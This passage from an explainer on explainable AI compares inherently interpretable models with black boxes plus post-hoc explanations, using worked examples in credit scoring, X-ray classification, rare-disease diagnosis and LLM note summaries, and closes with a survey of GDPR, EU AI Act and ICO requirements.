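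Higher trust in a model is good only if the model is trustworthy. Gambetti and colleagues call interviews, surveys and think-aloud sessions the best-known evaluation techniques. These can reveal why an explanation is confusing, but not whether it leads to correct decisions.

Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) began *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* with 274 papers on healthcare applications. They excluded 84 that had no user study, 39 that did not evaluate the explanation itself, and 18 whose participants lacked relevant knowledge. After further exclusions, 82 remained. They note that most papers in the field measure understanding, trust and performance. Performance covers the quality of decisions, but a study shows how well users notice the model's mistakes only if it includes enough wrong predictions and reports the results for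 those separately.

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, show that users' preferences among explanations can be misleading. They asked 32 clinicians, mostly nurses, to compare four ways of explaining a model that predicts from admission notes whether a patient will die in hospital. A written rationale was the most popular, with 15 votes, followed by LIME with 12. Eighteen clinicians agreed that written rationales increased their confidence.

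A separate language model wrote the rationales. It received the admission note and the prediction, then listed reasons for and against that outcome. It had no access to how the first model made its prediction, so the explanation clinicians liked most was plausible but had no built-in connection to that process. Hou and Wang also checked the examples beforehand to exclude obviously incorrect or irrelevant information, so their survey could not test whether clinicians would notice a bad explanation.

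Researchers can test how people use explanations by planting faults. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, they shuffled the features and their contributions in ten cases without telling the clinicians. If people do equally well with correct and shuffled explanations, they are probably not using the explanations' content. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes an experiment with faulty recommendations instead. Physicians examined six simulated patients with sepsis, received safe or unsafe AI advice, and had to prescribe treatment for the next hour.

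### Comparing the two approaches directly

The apartment experiments compared a readable model with an unexplained black box, and the heat-map experiment tested a black box with and without explanations. A hospital choosing between the two approaches would need an experiment in which some clinicians use an inherently interpretable model and others make the same decisions using a black box with post-hoc explanations. A limited search of papers from 2025 onwards found no such experiment, though one may exist.

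*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) makes a similar comparison without human participants. It builds a predictor from each method's explanations and measures how well that predictor performs the original task. The black box had an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for a GAM trained directly on the data and 0.895 for the predictor derived from SHAP. The paper concludes that a black box with explanations works well, because users keep its extra accuracy and lose little of what the GAM would have shown them.

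That conclusion assumes that users can get as much information from the explanations as a program can. The clinicians who still diagnosed pneumonia after seeing highlighted bones did not. Users of a GAM might do no better, since people who saw the apartment formula also overlooked its mistakes.

An experiment with people should also let the two models differ in accuracy. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues kept the predictions the same to isolate the effect of presentation, but a hospital that chooses a GAM over a black box gets different predictions as well as a different explanation. The experiment would need enough wrong predictions from each model for researchers to see which mistakes clinicians catch.

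## Choosing an explanation method

A hospital or bank that needs a model now can't wait for an experiment directly comparing the two approaches. It can still narrow its options by working through six steps in order, because an early answer often rules out otherwise attractive methods.

1. Name the question and the person asking it. A developer looking for mistakes needs something different from an applicant contesting a refusal. If errors do little harm and nobody would act on an explanation, testing the predictions is enough.
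2. Decide whether a typical-case description will do. Averages and samples cannot establish a claim about every input in a set. For that, someone has to verify the model or choose a form that guarantees the property.
3. Ask whether the decision concerns an intervention. Anyone choosing a treatment or a policy needs a causal graph they can defend, or an experiment.
4. Check the type of data, the number of records and what experts already know.
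5. Fit an interpretable model and a black box, and measure the gap between them on data like those the model will meet in use.
6. Test the explanation on its intended readers, and include wrong predictions in the test.

In the second step, choosing a model form that guarantees a property is often easier than verifying the property afterwards. For example, if a generalised additive model's curve for missed payments never falls, and no pair term falls as missed payments increase, another missed payment can't lower anyone's predicted risk of default.

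For the fourth step, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, advises organisations to prefer interpretable models and avoid black boxes when they use social data, meaning data about people's behaviour, demographics or culture, because of the risk of discrimination. It is more open to complex models for biological or physical data, such as those used to predict protein structures, though it warns that these data can also represent some groups badly. Readings from a phone's motion sensor count as social data if they are used to make decisions about individuals. A lender that uses GPS location to assess credit risk has to record what the location is supposed to indicate about the applicant.

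The fifth step should also include the organisation's current system, which the ICO recommends using as a baseline. A large Rashomon set makes it more likely that a readable model can match the black box, but fitting both tests this more directly.

The sixth step needs more readers than most studies have used. If readers overrule half of the wrong predictions when they see no explanation, and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 70% when they see one, a standard calculation gives about 90 judgements of wrong predictions in each group. With five wrong predictions per reader, each group needs at least 18 readers, and more in practice because one reader's answers tend to resemble each other.

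### Weighing an accuracy gap

Accuracy weights all errors equally, though they are rarely equally bad. Suppose a lender tests three models on a year's 10,000 applications, of which 1,000 would end in default. Approving someone who defaults costs €5,000, and refusing someone who would have repaid costs €500 in lost profit.

| Model | Defaulters approved | Good applicants refused | Accuracy | Cost of errors |
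|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAM | 320 | 900 | 87.8% | €2.05 million |
| Black box A | 300 | 880 | 88.2% | €1.94 million |
| Black box B | 340 | 800 | 88.6% | €2.10 million |

Black box B is the most accurate and also the most expensive, because it approves the most defaulters. Black box A saves €110,000 a year compared with the GAM.

Most of that saving comes from 20 defaulters, so the lender should check whether it could be chance. Both models judged the same applicants, so the check uses only the defaulters on whom they disagreed. Suppose the GAM alone approved 60 defaulters and black box A alone approved 40. If the two models were equally good at spotting defaulters, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time.

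If the saving is real, the lender can ask what a readable model would have to achieve to be worth it. Suppose a serious fault, such as a coding error in the income field, would cost €2 million if nobody noticed. The GAM pays for itself if being able to read it raises the yearly chance of catching such a fault by more than

110,000 / 2,000,000 = 5.5 percentage points

The lender can't measure this chance well, but it can judge whether 5.5 points is believable. That figure is more believable if developers study the model at length than if the lender relies on loan officers, because people in the apartment experiments often followed a formula's mistakes.

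The result also depends on whose costs are counted. If each wrongful refusal also does €1,000 of harm to the applicant, the totals become €2.95 million for the GAM, €2.82 million for A and €2.90 million for B, so the GAM drops from second place to last.

A real lender would have trouble filling in the column for good applicants refused, because people who don't get a loan never have the chance to repay it. To estimate that number, the lender could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay.

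### A credit decision

A refused applicant wants to know why the lender turned her down and what would have changed the answer. The records form a table and describe people's behaviour, so a GAM is the natural first choice. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 10%, or −2.2 in log-odds. Her score is

−3.0 (constant) + 0.9 (two missed payments) + 0.7 (high debt) − 0.2 (income) = −1.6

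which corresponds to a risk of 17%. With no missed payments, that term would be −0.1 and her risk 7%. With average debt, that term would be 0 and her risk 9%. Either change would have got her the loan.

The GAM gives exact reasons for every decision, and an auditor can confirm that race is not an input. But postcode or another input might stand in for race, and the auditor needs data on applicants' race to investigate this. The GAM's curves also describe past borrowers, so they don't show that paying off existing debt would make an applicant more likely to repay a new loan.

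If the GAM's errors still cost the lender much more than those of boosted trees after serious work to improve the GAM, the lender could switch to boosted trees. It would then query the model directly to answer applicants and use marginal SHAP scores to help auditors see which inputs the model uses. The ICO considers that standards for justifying credit decisions largely require transparent models in financial services, so a UK lender would need a strong case for switching.

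### An X-ray classifier

Doctors can't interpret individual pixels, so a GAM that uses pixels as inputs would be unreadable as well as inaccurate. The ICO accepts that the most effective image classifiers are likely to be opaque, and advises organisations to give safety and performance heavy weight when the stakes are high. For most hospitals, this suggests using a neural network and relying mainly on tests of its behaviour to show that it is safe.

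The developers should test the model on X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data, and report its errors separately for each type of machine and patient. Grad-CAM maps can suggest further tests. For example, if the maps often highlight a hospital tag, the developers can paste the tag onto 1,000 X-rays that lack it and count how many predictions change. If none do, they can be 95% confident that the tag changes fewer than about 0.3% of predictions on similar images.

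Such tests measure error rates for the patients sampled and can rule out only the shortcuts that somebody has thought of. They can't guarantee a correct answer for the next patient, and verification would cover only small changes to chosen images. The hospital also shouldn't expect heat maps to help its doctors notice mistakes, since their benefit in the trial with biased models was small and uncertain.

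Doctors can correct the findings that a concept bottleneck model predicts. This model would be the better choice if radiologists had labelled those findings on the training images and if it came close to the network's accuracy without leakage.

### A diagnosis with few records

Suppose a clinic has only 300 records of patients with a rare disease or similar conditions, but its specialists know which conditions cause which symptoms. A Bayesian network suits this case because the specialists can draw the arrows, leaving fewer numbers to estimate. The clinic can combine their estimate of each probability with its own records:

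estimate = (m × expert's probability + k) / (m + n)

Here k of the n patients in the records have the symptom, and m is the weight the clinic gives the expert's opinion, measured in patients. Suppose a specialist thinks 30% of patients with the disease have a fever, the clinic sets m to 20, and four of its first five patients have a fever. The estimate is (6 + 4) / 25 = 40%, while counting alone would give 80%. If 160 of 200 patients had a fever, the estimate would rise to 75%, because the expert's opinion matters less as records accumulate. Setting m too high is risky because outside figures may fit the clinic's patients poorly, as they did in the atrial fibrillation study.

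The finished network can give a probability when some test results are missing, and the specialists can check every table. But the clinic can't measure its accuracy precisely. If the network predicts correctly for 48 of the 60 patients held back for testing, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 70% and 90%, so a competing model that scored five points higher might be no better. The clinic also can't confirm the direction of every arrow from its records, which matters if doctors want to use the network to choose treatments.

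Once the clinic has several thousand records, it should compare the network with a GAM. It should try a pretrained tabular model now, because such models do well on small tables, and switch to it if it is clearly more accurate on patients from other clinics.

### A large language model

Suppose a hospital wants a large language model to summarise a patient's notes for the next doctor. It will probably use a black-box model, because existing interpretable language models are either much smaller or cost much more to run for the same ability.

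The doctor mainly needs to know whether the summary is correct. She can check this without understanding the model if each sentence links to the passage in the notes that supports it. The link helps even if the model relied on something else when writing the sentence, because she can compare the sentence with the passage herself. She would still need to look through the notes for anything important the summary left out.

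The hospital can also change one fact in the notes and check whether the summary changes. For example, it could switch the patient's sex in 500 sets of notes where sex is medically irrelevant, and count how many summaries give a different level of urgency. Language models can produce different text from the same input, so the hospital should run the unchanged notes twice for comparison. If the urgency changes in 40 cases after the switch and in 30 between the two unchanged runs, the patient's sex explains about 10 of the 500, or 2%.

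These tests measure how often the model makes mistakes on ordinary notes and how sensitive it is to particular facts. They don't show how it writes summaries or what it will do with very unusual notes. Asking the model for its reasons produces more text, which may sound plausible without accurately describing how it wrote the summary. Researchers with access to the model's internals can use attribution graphs to investigate a specific failure, but they often don't find a satisfying answer.

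The choice would change if the hospital wanted a decision, such as whether to refer the patient. The language model could then extract symptoms from the notes into a table, a doctor could correct the table, and a GAM or points table could make the recommendation.

### Combining the approaches

That referral system uses a black box to read the input and an inherently interpretable model to reach the conclusion. An image classifier can feed a Bayesian network in the same way, but its output must be converted first. For example, a classifier might output a 90% probability of a white patch in the lung, which is odds of 9 to 1. If half of its training images had a patch, the odds before seeing the image were 1 to 1, so the image multiplied them by 9. In a clinic where only 5% of patients have a patch, the odds start at 1 to 19. The same image raises them to 9 to 19, a probability of 32%. A Bayesian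 network that used the 90% without converting it would greatly overstate the evidence.

The conversion assumes that the classifier's probabilities are accurate and that patches look the same in both places. The classifier and the Bayesian network can also count the same evidence twice. If the classifier's scores reflect how sick the patient is, and the network includes severity as a separate variable, severity will affect the diagnosis through both. A doctor can follow every step after the classifier's report, but she would have trouble spotting this double counting.

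A simple model can also replace a black box after learning to imitate it, as the logic networks did. Suppose a small decision tree gives the same yes-or-no answer as a black box in 95% of cases, and the black box is right in 90%. If the tree is only used to explain the black box, it gets 5% of the black box's decisions wrong. If it replaces the black box, it makes the decisions itself, so reading it shows the real reasons for every one. The tree's accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on which model is right when they disagree, so developers have to measure it against real outcomes. The tree may also have copied the black box's shortcuts, though these are easier to find and remove in a small tree.

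The ICO found that some banks and insurers use only interpretable models for decisions about customers, but train black-box "challenger" models on the same data as benchmarks and to find useful combinations of features. The ICO advises them to document their use of challengers, and to hold a challenger to the same standard of explanation if its results reach the staff who make decisions.

Developers can likewise use post-hoc tools only for debugging. In LIME's explanations, the newsgroup classifier appeared to rely on the word "Posting", and anyone could confirm the problem by counting words. A misleading explanation wastes some of a developer's time, but it could do a patient much greater harm. Developers who find nothing suspicious may still wrongly assume that the model is sound.

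### What the law asks

EU law gives some people a right to an explanation, and the UK regulator recommends interpretable models for some uses, but neither requires an inherently interpretable model.

The most specific duty to explain comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes case C-203/22, in which an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. If the company believes this would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see.

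The words "actually applied" suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation is not enough. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. A lender can do this for a black box by rerunning the application with altered inputs. Using a readable model is not enough by itself, since the Court held that just handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.

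The EU's AI Act adds two duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including employment, education and credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Annex I covers products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices.

According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, if an organisation uses the output of an Annex III system to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, a person who considers herself harmed can ask that organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations". These must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it may add little in cases like the Austrian one. It does not cover an X-ray classifier that is high-risk only because it is a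 medical device.

In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Omnibus. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives the article a start date of 2 August 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus did not move the Act's general start date. But the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before those rules apply.

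Article 13, as published on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires companies that supply high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Suppliers must also provide instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. They need to include information that helps explain the output only "where applicable". *Transparency and Provision of Information*, engineering guidance from aai-institute, treats explainability techniques as one way to help meet these requirements.

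The Omnibus, published as the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moves the start of Article 13 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Commission can also limit Article 13 for Annex I products whose own safety laws offer equivalent protection, so an X-ray classifier's final duties are still uncertain. In May 2026, Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported that the Commission would follow its draft on classification with guidelines on compliance.

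The ICO's guidance, as of September 2025, comes closest to favouring one kind of model. Besides advising against black boxes for social data, the ICO asks organisations to use techniques that are as interpretable as the application allows. It still permits a black box if the organisation has considered the risks in advance, can manage the system responsibly, and can give the people affected meaningful information about each result. The organisation should also record how it came to choose a black box.
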